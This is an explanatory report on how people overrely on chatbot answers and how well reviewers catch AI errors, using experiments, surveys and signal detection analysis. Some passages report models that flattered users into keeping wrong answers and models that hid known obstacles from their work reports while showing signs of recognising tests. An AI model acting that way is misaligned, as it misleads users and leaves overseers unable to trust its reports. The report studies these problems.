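confidence = 1 − (answers that contradict the sentence ÷ all repeated answers)

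They then averaged this over all the sentences in which the model used a given phrase, such as "I think". For GPT-5, a phrase's average on one set of questions differed from the model's confidence by 11 percentage points on similar questions and by 26 points on a different kind of question. Someone who has learned how much confidence "probably" indicates in a chatbot's answers about history can't assume it indicates the same in answers about housing law.

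The models distinguished fairly consistently between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without hedges, most of the models for which they give a comparison ranked the remaining phrases much less consistently. Readers can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but much less from whether it writes "perhaps" or "it is likely". Liu and Cohan's measure is also limited because it counts a model as fully confident if it repeats the same falsehood every time.

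Readers also differ in how much confidence they perceive in an answer. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages how sure an AI seemed to be of its answers. Japanese readers saw less confidence in strongly worded answers than readers of the other languages did, while Italian and Hindi readers saw more confidence in doubtful ones. Only seven to ten people rated each language, so these differences are tentative. Models assign higher probabilities than people do to phrases such as "unlikely", according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). If a model chooses its words on that scale, some of its hedges will sound more doubtful to people than its estimate warrants.

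Chatbots more often express too much confidence than too little. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94 per cent, regardless of the quality of their explanations. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes stated confidence as often too high, but lists several training and prompting methods that improve it.

Models may be overconfident partly because of how developers measure progress. Most tests penalise a wrong answer no more than a blank, so a model that always guesses will outscore one that sometimes declines to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that this scoring reinforces overconfidence during training, and introduces a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer.

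On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79 per cent right and a net score of 67. These figures imply that it answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 9 per cent. When it did not have the right answer, it therefore gave a wrong one more than half of the time. Two versions of Gemini 4 did so only 4 per cent of the time, so a high rate of wrong guesses is avoidable. This rate measures restraint rather than knowledge, though, and a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, came close with 8 per cent.

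An answer can also sound too certain because a caveat is missing. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and examined their answers to 22 of them. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many answers were accurate, but that the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Such an answer may mislead a tenant in Glasgow, for example, even if it contains no invented facts or boastful phrases.

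### When the expectation breaks

An obvious mistake can quickly undo a good impression. Anthis and colleagues saw bids fall in their own experiment, and they cite research on algorithm aversion in which people penalized a simple algorithm more harshly than a human adviser for similar errors. In a 2023 study by Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues that used a betting game, a few confidently wrong answers damaged people's trust in the AI, and that trust recovered very slowly.

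Losing trust in the chatbot could help or harm the housing association. An employee who spots the wrong damp figure will probably check the other figures on the page, but might also stop using the chatbot to reword letters, a task it does well.

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) argues that obvious errors are becoming rarer while plausible ones still get through. The remaining errors are the ones users are least likely to notice, so users have fewer occasions to lower their expectations. The chatbot's response can also weaken a user's justified doubts. Axios describes a Harvard study of professionals at the Boston Consulting Group who challenged answers they believed were wrong. The more they objected, the more the model tried to persuade them, sometimes with flattery.

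Polished writing can arouse suspicion when readers associate polish with AI. In experiments published by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in 2023, 4,600 participants could not tell AI-written personal profiles from human ones, and wrongly took contractions and the word "I" as signs of a human author. But in a 2025 study by Jenna Russell and colleagues, five people who often used language models for writing judged whether AI had written each of 300 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one.

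Readers who know why a text reads smoothly may stop treating the smoothness as a sign of quality, and may even overcorrect. Oppenheimer found a similar effect with a page that was hard to read because the printer was low on toner. Readers who could see the cause rated the page's author as more intelligent than readers of a normal copy did. By analogy, some people may mark down a well-written page because it sounds like a chatbot, regardless of its content.

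Readers who recognise the style can identify the likely author, but they can't use style to find the error, because the sentence with the wrong figure sounds no more like AI than those around it. A board member who distrusts the whole summary because of its tidy phrasing may reject 39 correct statements along with the incorrect one about damp.

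## How often users accept wrong answers

In several experiments, people who used a chatbot for a task of their own accepted most of the wrong answers it gave them. They accepted about 80 per cent of the wrong answers on a set of reasoning puzzles, and in a comparison of cars, all 27 people who received a wrong answer chose the wrong car. How far these figures apply to the housing association's employee depends on where the errors came from and what participants stood to lose.

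### How researchers measure acceptance

The simplest design gives a chatbot to one group and not to another. Suppose 100 employees summarise a tenant survey with a chatbot that gets the figure for damp wrong, and another 100 write the summary alone. If 70 people in the first group and 10 in the second report a wrong figure, the chatbot caused about 60 of the 70 errors. Without the second group, a researcher would attribute all 70 errors to the chatbot. But the comparison can't show which people the chatbot misled, or whether they checked its answer badly or not at all.

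Researchers can see whether people change their minds by asking for an answer, showing the AI's advice and then asking again, as in the flood-budget experiment. Someone who drops a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one has overrelied even by the strict definition, which requires that the person would have done better alone. However, giving a first answer makes people think about the question before they see the advice. Few people do this when they ask a chatbot for a summary, so the design may underestimate everyday overreliance.

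Both designs need wrong answers, and a good model may not produce enough of them. Researchers therefore often plant errors, so that they can show everyone the same mistakes and count exactly how many are accepted. Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones, and they are usually far more common. If half of the answers in an experiment are wrong, researchers can still estimate the share of wrong answers that people accept, but not how many errors they would pass on in a normal week.

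### Reasoning puzzles and "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used planted errors and also tested people without AI. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants, including a small extra online sample. Each person answered seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

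Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time. The errors were therefore artificial, but they resembled mistakes people make on their own.

In the first experiment, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 could not. Those who could use it consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

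The second figure overstates the harm, because many of these people would have got the question wrong anyway. Participants without the chatbot answered only 45.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Those with access to it, who did not always consult it, got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when its answer was wrong. The wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. If all of that loss came from the 52.8 per cent of cases in which people consulted the chatbot, they gave about 27 fewer right answers per 100 consultations (14.3 ÷ 0.528). The overreliance rate by the strict definition would then be nearer to 27 per cent than to 80. This estimate assumes that the people who consulted the chatbot would otherwise have done as well as the group without it.

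Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. Their average confidence was 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 in the other group, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately and were about as sure when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Still, the answers they felt surer of were somewhat more likely to be correct.

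Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning about the question. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over one step, such as a sum, and keeps thinking about the rest. In their theory, AI is a third system of thought beside the two that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous, fast intuition and slow deliberation. According to a Wharton Executive Education article for managers (2026), they believe the third system now influences decisions as much as the other two.

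Seven puzzles cannot establish a claim that broad. The experiments also recorded people's answers but not how they reached them, so the results don't show whether someone read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing or copied the number without reading.

### Searching for a car

Real errors can be just as persuasive. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose between two SUVs for a delivery business, five times. The right choice was the SUV with more cargo space relative to its length. Fifty-one participants searched with GPT-3.5, a language model that answered in sentences, and the others used an ordinary search engine that returned links.

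The first four comparisons were easy for the model. The fifth involved a 2020 Toyota 4Runner, which the researchers chose because GPT-3.5 tended to mix up the figures for its cargo space with the rear seats up and folded down.

| | Language model | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per comparison | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Right choice, easy comparisons | 95.3% | 92.3% |
| Right choice, misleading comparison | 47% | 93% |

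The 47 per cent who chose correctly on the last comparison were the 24 people who got a right answer from the model, in some cases because they had put the question in their own words instead of pasting in the instructions. The other 27 got a wrong answer, and all of them chose the wrong car. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, adds that the wrong cargo figure was abnormally small, yet nobody who saw it asked again.

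The two groups rated their search results as about equally reliable. The group using the language model enjoyed the experience much more, rating it 4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for the group using ordinary search. A list of links takes longer to work through, but people who open two websites can see when the sites give conflicting information.

In a second experiment, with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether colours could prompt people to check. The tool now used the older GPT-3. One version marked measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50 per cent or less, and another also marked the more probable ones in green. On a misleading comparison, 26 per cent of people chose correctly without colours, 53 per cent with red alone and 58 per cent with both.

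The colours worked mainly by getting people to ask again. Among participants who had requested the whole comparison in one question, 15 of the 31 who saw colours asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of the 19 who saw none. Asking again was unusually effective because the researchers had partly arranged the errors, giving the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one about the misleading pair. An ordinary chatbot may repeat its mistake when asked again.

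### Errors left in a draft

The study by Liu and colleagues involved a draft, unlike the two experiments described above. Its 77 participants, recruited from two universities, had 15 minutes for each of three tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4. They ranked objects by usefulness for survival in the desert or on the moon, summarised a 700-word article about sneezing and planned a trip to Copenhagen.

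The researchers planted errors in all three tasks. The chatbot's ranking was wrong, its summary contained 11 errors and its travel advice contained 20. In one of the summary's errors, sneezing flushes out "cells" instead of the article's "particulates". The researchers also instructed the chatbot to defend these errors if questioned. The summary task is the most similar to the housing association's, because participants had the source on the same screen.

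Liu and colleagues scored overreliance on the summary and trip tasks as the share of planted errors that remained in a participant's final text. For the ranking task, the score depended on how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it, relative to the other participants. They used the scores to find out what people who kept many errors did differently, so the results are more useful for recognising overreliance than for estimating how common it is.

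A browser extension recorded each participant's clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. Software then divided the records into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones. After discarding groups that did not hold up in data reserved for testing, the researchers had 54 left, of which 18 were clearly linked to high or low overreliance. They describe five patterns.

| Behaviour | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
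|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three a minute, sometimes followed by edits |
| Reading the task first (summary, trip) | Not found | Scrolled through the task page at the start |
| Consulting the chatbot (ranking) | Went back to it for each object | Read its answer, then ranked the objects independently |
| Editing (summary) | Scrolled fast and pasted a long passage | Changed particular words and phrases |
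| Hesitating (ranking) | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | Not found |

The people who hesitated had noticed that something might be wrong. One of them discussed the disagreement with the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me". The chatbot had been instructed to stand by its errors, so questioning it further could only produce more arguments for them. The pattern comes from just nine participants, but it suggests that doubting an answer helps little unless the user checks another source.

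These patterns are correlations, and some have innocent explanations. A person who pastes a whole paragraph may already have read it carefully. The software also labeled every stretch of activity with the participant's score for the entire task, so the scores don't show whether an error got through during that stretch. The researchers had told participants to use the chatbot and warned that they might earn less if they did not take the study seriously, so some of the copying may have been an attempt to follow instructions.

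### What workers report

Researchers can reach far more people with a survey than in a laboratory, but they can't check the answers. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a project of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They included more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Among employees who use AI, 66 per cent said they had relied on its output at work without evaluating it.

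That 66 per cent consists of 24 per cent who said they did so "rarely" and 42 per cent who answered "sometimes", "often" or "very often". Someone who once pasted in an unchecked sentence therefore counts towards the 66 per cent as much as someone who does so every day.

The question also did not cover whether the output was wrong, so the answers measure unchecked use, not overreliance. The housing association's employee would have counted for sending the summary unread even if the chatbot had given the right damp figure. In a separate question, 56 per cent said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. They could only report mistakes they knew about, so the employee would have answered "never" on the afternoon the summary went out.

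Gillespie and colleagues kept the survey anonymous, but warn that people may still have understated behaviour that looks bad. Respondents may also have disagreed about whether a quick read counts as evaluating. The survey is good evidence that unchecked use is widespread and that many workers know they do it, but it cannot provide an error rate. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) dates the survey to between November 2024 and January 2025, so the answers describe work with models that are now about two years old.

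### Who accepts more wrong answers

Shaw and Nave varied time pressure in their second experiment (485 people) and the stakes in their third (450 people). The table shows how often people followed the chatbot's answers when they consulted it.

| Conditions | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% |
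| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

People with a time limit did not follow more wrong answers, and they consulted the chatbot about as often as people without one. But the limit reduced their accuracy when solving the puzzles by themselves from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Time pressure may matter more for a long draft, where checking can take half an hour, than for a short puzzle. In the Melbourne survey, employees who felt more strain at work also reported more complacent use of AI (a correlation of 0.31), though strain may not be the cause.

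Higher stakes had a clearer effect. Participants in the last row earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been correct. They followed fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers and slightly more of its right ones, so they were judging its answers better, not just trusting it less. Because the reward and the feedback came together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Most office work doesn't provide such immediate feedback. Liu and colleagues suggest that in high-stakes work people might instead defer to AI to protect themselves from blame, but the tasks in their own study carried little risk.

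Attitude to AI was the most consistent personal factor. In the first experiment, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. However, they filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so following the chatbot may also have raised their trust. Gillespie and colleagues similarly found that employees with more trust in AI at work reported doing less to evaluate it critically, such as checking its accuracy or considering its limitations.

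AI literacy, which covers knowledge of AI, training and skill in using it, was the strongest predictor of critical engagement in the survey. Among employees with AI training, 53 per cent said they engaged critically most of the time or always, compared with 40 per cent of those without it. But 63 per cent of trained employees also reported complacent or inappropriate use, compared with 46 per cent of untrained employees, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often they used AI. That category includes breaches of company policy such as uploading confidential data, so it is only partly about unchecked answers. Trained employees may also be better at recognising their own lapses.

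There is less evidence on expertise. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were much less likely to follow wrong answers. But the test measured general reasoning rather than subject knowledge, and neither their experiments nor the car comparisons tested experts against novices. Expertise should help most when it gives people an expectation to check the answer against. An employee who remembered last year's damp figure might have questioned 43 per cent, whereas a new colleague would have had no reason to. Even so, the studies of older automation reviewed by Parasuraman and Manzey found the same bias in experts.

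### When accepting answers unchecked makes sense

One objection to all these studies is that people have good reason to follow a system that is usually right. Shaw and Nave agree that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice, and their results support the objection more strongly than the phrase "cognitive surrender" suggests. The researchers made the chatbot give wrong advice half of the time, yet people with access to it got about 51 per cent of the questions right overall, compared with 45.8 per cent for those without it.

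The same figures give a rough break-even point. If q is the share of the chatbot's answers that are right, access to it improves the average score when

71.0 × q + 31.5 × (1 − q) > 45.8

which is true when q is above about 36 per cent. In these puzzles, though, every question counts equally and a wrong answer costs nothing beyond the missed point. At work, one wrong figure can cost more than dozens of right ones save.

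Whether to check a particular statement depends on four quantities: the chance p that it is wrong, the chance d that a check would catch the error, the cost L of letting the error through and the cost c of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Suppose that looking up one figure takes an employee a minute, worth 50 pence, and catches 90 per cent of errors. The costs below are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on what the figure is used for.

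| Use of the figure | Cost of an error | Check if the error rate is above |
|---|---|---|
| Opening time for a day out | £5 | 11% |
| Number in an internal note | £50 | 1.1% |
| Number in a grant application | £500 | 0.11% |

If a better model cuts the error rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the employee can reasonably stop checking the internal note but should still check the grant application. The models in these experiments, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, all have successors that make fewer mistakes, so accepting an answer unchecked is more often sensible in 2026 than it was when the researchers collected their data.

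Error rates vary by task. Claude Fable 5.2 had an error rate of about 12 per cent on the factual-recall test, but its rate is probably much lower when it copies a number from a survey it has been given. Small error rates also add up. If a page has 40 statements, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 33 per cent (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). It is sensible to check only the few statements where a mistake would do serious harm.

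This defence of unchecked acceptance holds only if people adjust their checking to the risk. Some evidence suggests that they partly do. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected twice as many wrong answers when they were paid for accuracy and received feedback. The people comparing cars earned no bonus for a right choice, so a quick answer was a reasonable use of their time. Over five comparisons, using the language model saved them about nine minutes but lowered their average accuracy from about 92 to 86 per cent. Someone actually buying an SUV would want to spend the extra time.

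But people can adjust only to risks they notice. The 27 people who chose the wrong car had just seen the model handle four easy comparisons, and its fifth answer contained no sign that the 4Runner was different. An average error rate is of little help to users when mistakes cluster in particular questions and they don't know which ones.

Errors may also harm someone other than the person who skips the check. The housing association's employee saves a minute by not opening the survey, but the board suffers most of the harm from a wrong figure. If the employee counts only their own time, skipping the check looks sensible even when it leaves the association worse off.

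## How well people find errors in AI-generated work

The housing association could ask a second employee to check every summary before the board sees it. Unlike the first employee, this reviewer would have the survey open and would only look for mistakes. Colleagues soon learn to ignore someone who queries everything, so the reviewer would have to find the wrong figures without also querying dozens of correct ones.

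### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists analyse this kind of task with signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s. A reviewer deciding whether a statement is wrong is like a radar operator deciding whether a faint blip is an aircraft. Flagging a wrong statement is a hit, passing one is a miss, and flagging a correct statement is a false alarm. The hit rate is the error detection rate, or 100 per cent minus the overreliance rate. The false alarm rate corresponds to the underreliance rate.

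The theory assumes that each statement makes the reviewer more or less suspicious. Wrong statements cause more suspicion on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer flags every statement that exceeds a certain level of suspicion, called the threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how far apart the wrong and correct statements are on average:

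d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Ada rejected 80 per cent of a chatbot's wrong answers and 5 per cent of its right ones, which gives her a d′ of 2.49. Ben rejected 20 per cent of both, so his d′ is zero.

A reviewer can miss more errors without becoming worse at telling correct statements from incorrect ones. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 statements, 100 of which are incorrect.

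| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Errors missed, of 100 | Correct statements flagged, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 23 | 204 |
| Higher threshold | 50% | 7% | 1.5 | 50 | 60 |
| Very high threshold | 31% | 2% | 1.5 | 69 | 20 |
| Low threshold, less sensitive | 50% | 23% | 0.75 | 50 | 204 |

The first three rows could describe the same person before and after a manager complains about needless queries. The reviewers in the second and last rows miss the same number of errors, but the one in the second row needs to query more, while the one in the last row needs better information, such as an open copy of the survey. A researcher who counts only missed errors can't tell these two cases apart.

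### When the checker gets help from AI

Reviewers increasingly have an AI assistant of their own. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions. Among other things, the raters judged facts about different cultures, whether a chatbot was lying and whether a robot's plan was dangerous. The researchers chose material on which both people and models make many mistakes. Three raters answered each question in each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

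In one condition, raters worked alone. In another, they saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, with short explanations. The answers appeared in random order, and raters weren't shown which one Sonnet ranked highest. The researchers also had Sonnet answer every question by itself, to look separately at the questions it got wrong. The table gives the raters' accuracy, and its first row is calculated from other figures in the paper.

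| | Share of questions | Raters alone | Raters with Sonnet's candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 65.3% | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| Sonnet wrong | 34.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All questions | 100% | 62.5% | 61.7% |

Overall accuracy barely moved, but the raters corrected far fewer of the model's errors. As a share of all questions, useful corrections fell by almost half:

raters alone: 34.7% × 36.7% = 12.7%

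with Sonnet's candidates: 34.7% × 20.6% = 7.1%

That is a loss of 5.6 percentage points, or about 220 questions. On the questions that Sonnet got right, the raters gained 4.8 points, which almost made up for it. But that gain is of little use to an organisation that employs people to catch the model's errors, because the model already had those answers right. Such an organisation would miss the loss if it looked only at the overall score, which changed little.

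In the third condition, Google's Gemini divided each question into parts and filled in its high-confidence answers, which the raters could edit. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent, but accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong by itself fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent.

A rough signal detection analysis can count any answer that differs from the model's as a flag. On that basis, Gemini's help lowered the hit rate from 36 to 22 per cent and the false alarm rate from 22 to 11 per cent. Sensitivity stayed about the same (d′ was 0.41 before and 0.45 after), so the raters had mainly become more willing to agree with the model. With Sonnet's candidates, d′ fell from 0.38 to 0.16, so the raters also became worse at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. These values are too low in absolute terms, because on questions with several possible answers a rater could disagree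 with the model and still be wrong, and the calculation counts that as a miss.

The robot plans are the closest to a real inspection task. Raters working alone recognised 89.7 per cent of the detailed dangerous plans. The share fell to 81.2 per cent with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9 per cent with Gemini's help, while accuracy on safe plans rose. Both changes would occur if the raters had become less willing to call a plan dangerous.

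The raters didn't know which answer was Sonnet's favourite, so they could not have deferred to it. Yet when the favourite was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time on the questions about lying. Picking at random from two or three candidates would have done much better. The raters were apparently drawn to the same wrong answer as the model, or found its explanation the most convincing.

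Shi, Christ and colleagues caution that these observational comparisons do not establish that the help caused the drop. They collected the three conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random, so the groups may have differed in ability. Each form of help also used a different model. On two of the eight datasets, the model could search the web when it answered alone but not when it helped the raters. One of these datasets was a set of factual questions on which raters were 26.3 points less accurate with Sonnet's candidates, perhaps because the candidates were worse than the answers Sonnet could find by searching.

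The unassisted raters' one advantage over a second AI model was that their errors correlated less with a model's errors (0.41) than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors did with each other (0.60). Someone who could always choose correctly between Sonnet's answer and the unassisted raters' answer would have scored 78.0 per cent, well above either alone. Human reviewers are therefore valuable mostly because they make different mistakes from the model, and the raters in this study lost part of that value when they saw the model's suggestions.

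### Missing facts

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write a note for the doctor to approve. *For the record*, a review of research on these tools, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. But speech recognition errors tend to be wrong words, which often look out of place. A language model's mistakes are harder to see, and some are omissions.

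The most common errors in AI scribes' notes are omissions, which are facts that came up in the consultation and should be in the note but aren't. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits by people in which omissions made up 54 to 86 per cent of all errors. To find an omission, a reviewer has to start from the consultation and check whether each important fact is in the note, because checking the note sentence by sentence won't show what is missing.

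AI models that check consultation notes are very poor at noticing missing facts. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. They removed a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered one in the other 202. They gave the notes and the consultation transcript to eight versions of an AI judge, and measured how often each version scored the flawed note below the other. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. The rates were between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for missing ones.

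Doctors may not find omissions harder to spot than other errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review the drafts. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. This counts against the suggestion in *For the record* that omissions are particularly hard for people to identify. It doesn't show that doctors find most omissions, since both rates could be low.

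The result could be because doctors know what a reply about a new drug should contain, so they may notice a missing warning as quickly as a wrong dose. A reviewer at the housing association would need similar knowledge to notice an omission, such as remembering that last year's summary had a paragraph on mould.

Repetition makes some omissions harder to find. In one case that Fox and colleagues constructed, a critical finding is missing from the examination section of the note, but the doctor's conclusions still refer to it. Even their two best detection methods failed on omissions of this kind. About a third of the facts they mapped in the correct notes appeared in more than one place, so such repetition is common. A person may also remember reading the fact and not notice that it is missing from the section where the next doctor will look for it.

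It can also be unclear whether a missing fact is an error, because a summary has to leave most things out. Fox and colleagues checked 98 notes written by clinicians against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other, and missing facts were the most common kind in the first. The standard was strict, and a concise note can be good without every detail, so two reviewers without an agreed list of essential facts may disagree about what is missing. Because clinicians' notes also contain discrepancies, it is unfair to compare an AI draft with an imagined flawless human one.

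*Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of general practitioners in the United Kingdom, asked 141 users of ambient AI tools about the mistakes they find. Forty-four per cent reported errors in 10 to 30 per cent of their notes, and about half considered the errors insignificant or minor. These answers cover only the errors the doctors noticed. In a separate audit by Fox and colleagues, 31.3 per cent of 565 notes from three commercial scribes had at least one verified failure. The survey and the audit covered different products and used different standards, so we can't compare their figures to work out how many errors the doctors missed.

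Some of the failures in that audit should have been easy for the doctor to catch. Two of the three scribes recorded a physical examination in their notes of telephone consultations. The doctor who made the call knows that no examination took place, but a colleague who reads the note a month later will probably assume that one did.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

A reviewer can discover an invented court case by looking it up in a database. Discovering that a real case does not support the lawyer's claim takes more work. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, describes a court filing that cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*. The case exists and the citation was accurate, but the quoted sentence does not appear in the court's opinion.

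To measure how well AI models detect such errors, Verma altered real citations from court opinions and legal briefs. Some alterations replaced the case with an unrelated one. The hardest alterations changed only the page number, for instance from 105 to 112, so the citation pointed to a page about the same dispute but often a different legal issue. The models read the lawyer's paragraph and the cited text and decided whether the text supported the claim.

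All fourteen model configurations caught at least 93 per cent of the unrelated cases, but only 37 to 61 per cent of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52 to 83 per cent of those in briefs. When they failed, they had usually accepted a page because it was about the right subject. The share of errors caught is not enough to judge a checker, as the results for three of the models show. The figures are for court opinions, and d′ is calculated from the other two columns.

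| Model | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 1.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 1.39 |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the three, caught the most citations to wrong pages, but only because it flagged so many citations, valid or not. Gemini and Claude were equally good at telling valid citations from invalid ones, but Claude missed more errors because it had a higher threshold for flagging a citation. When Verma told the models to verify that the cited page supported the claim, they caught more of the wrong pages but also flagged more valid citations. All three models have successors, which may do better.

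People can judge whether citations are correct reasonably well when that is all they have to do. Three legal analysts judged a sample of the citations, and their answers matched the intended ones 88 per cent of the time for court opinions and 84 per cent for briefs. Agreement was also high for the changed page numbers. However, Verma used the analysts to check that the altered citations were wrong, not to measure human skill, and 23 citations from each collection are too few for a precise estimate. A lawyer with sixty citations to check in an evening may also only confirm that each case exists.

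The same thing can happen outside legal work. The chatbot's summary might say that 43 per cent of homes have damp and cite page 12 of the survey. The reviewer opens page 12, finds a table about damp and ticks the figure off, although the 43 per cent in that table is for the north block alone. A page reference usually makes a claim easier to check, but it can also lead a hurried reviewer to stop checking once they see that the page covers the right topic.

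### Obstacles that the chatbot does not mention

A chatbot working on a longer task may run into a problem and finish anyway. For example, if it is asked to summarize two survey files and can't open the second, it may summarize only the first. If it reports the problem, the reviewer knows where to look. Otherwise, a reviewer who compares the summary with the first file will find nothing wrong, even though the summary leaves out half of the material.

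OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The two models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

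OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the card's summary that both models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". "Known" means that the model had met the obstacle and could have reported it, whereas a model can produce a wrong figure without any sign in its own work that something has gone wrong.

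The tests measured the models' behaviour, so they do not show how often users notice. They may also understate the problem in ordinary use, because a model may report more carefully when it recognises that it is being tested. According to the same summary, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

To find a problem that a chatbot didn't report, such as a file it couldn't open, reviewers need a list of what it should have used and a record of what it did use. They can't find the problem by reading the finished page more closely. A colleague who leaves something out without saying so may look uneasy and can be asked about it later, but a chatbot's closing message will look just as confident if it opened only one of two files.

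### When errors are rare

As models improve, reviewers will meet fewer errors, and they may find a smaller share of those that remain. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

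In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that people who saw few targets also raised fewer false alarms. These people had mainly raised their threshold for reporting a target, and could still tell targets from clutter about as well as when targets were common.

Raising the threshold when errors are rare is partly sensible. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible should flag a statement when

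P(this much suspicion | wrong) ÷ P(this much suspicion | right) > [P(right) ÷ P(wrong)] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

As wrong statements become rarer, the right-hand side grows, so the reviewer needs stronger evidence of an error before flagging a statement. The table shows the hit rate of an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 1.5, as in the earlier example.

| Share of statements that are wrong | Hit rate if a miss costs the same as a false alarm | Hit rate if a miss costs 20 times as much |
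|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | over 99% |
| 10% | 24% | 90% |
| 2% | 3% | 56% |

Suppose the housing association switches from a chatbot that gets 10 per cent of statements wrong to one that gets 2 per cent wrong, and that missing an error is 20 times as bad as querying a correct statement. In 1,000 statements, the ideal reviewer would miss 10 of the 100 errors with the old chatbot and 9 of the 20 with the new one, so almost as many errors would reach the board. The main benefit is that the reviewer would query about 90 correct statements instead of more than 370.

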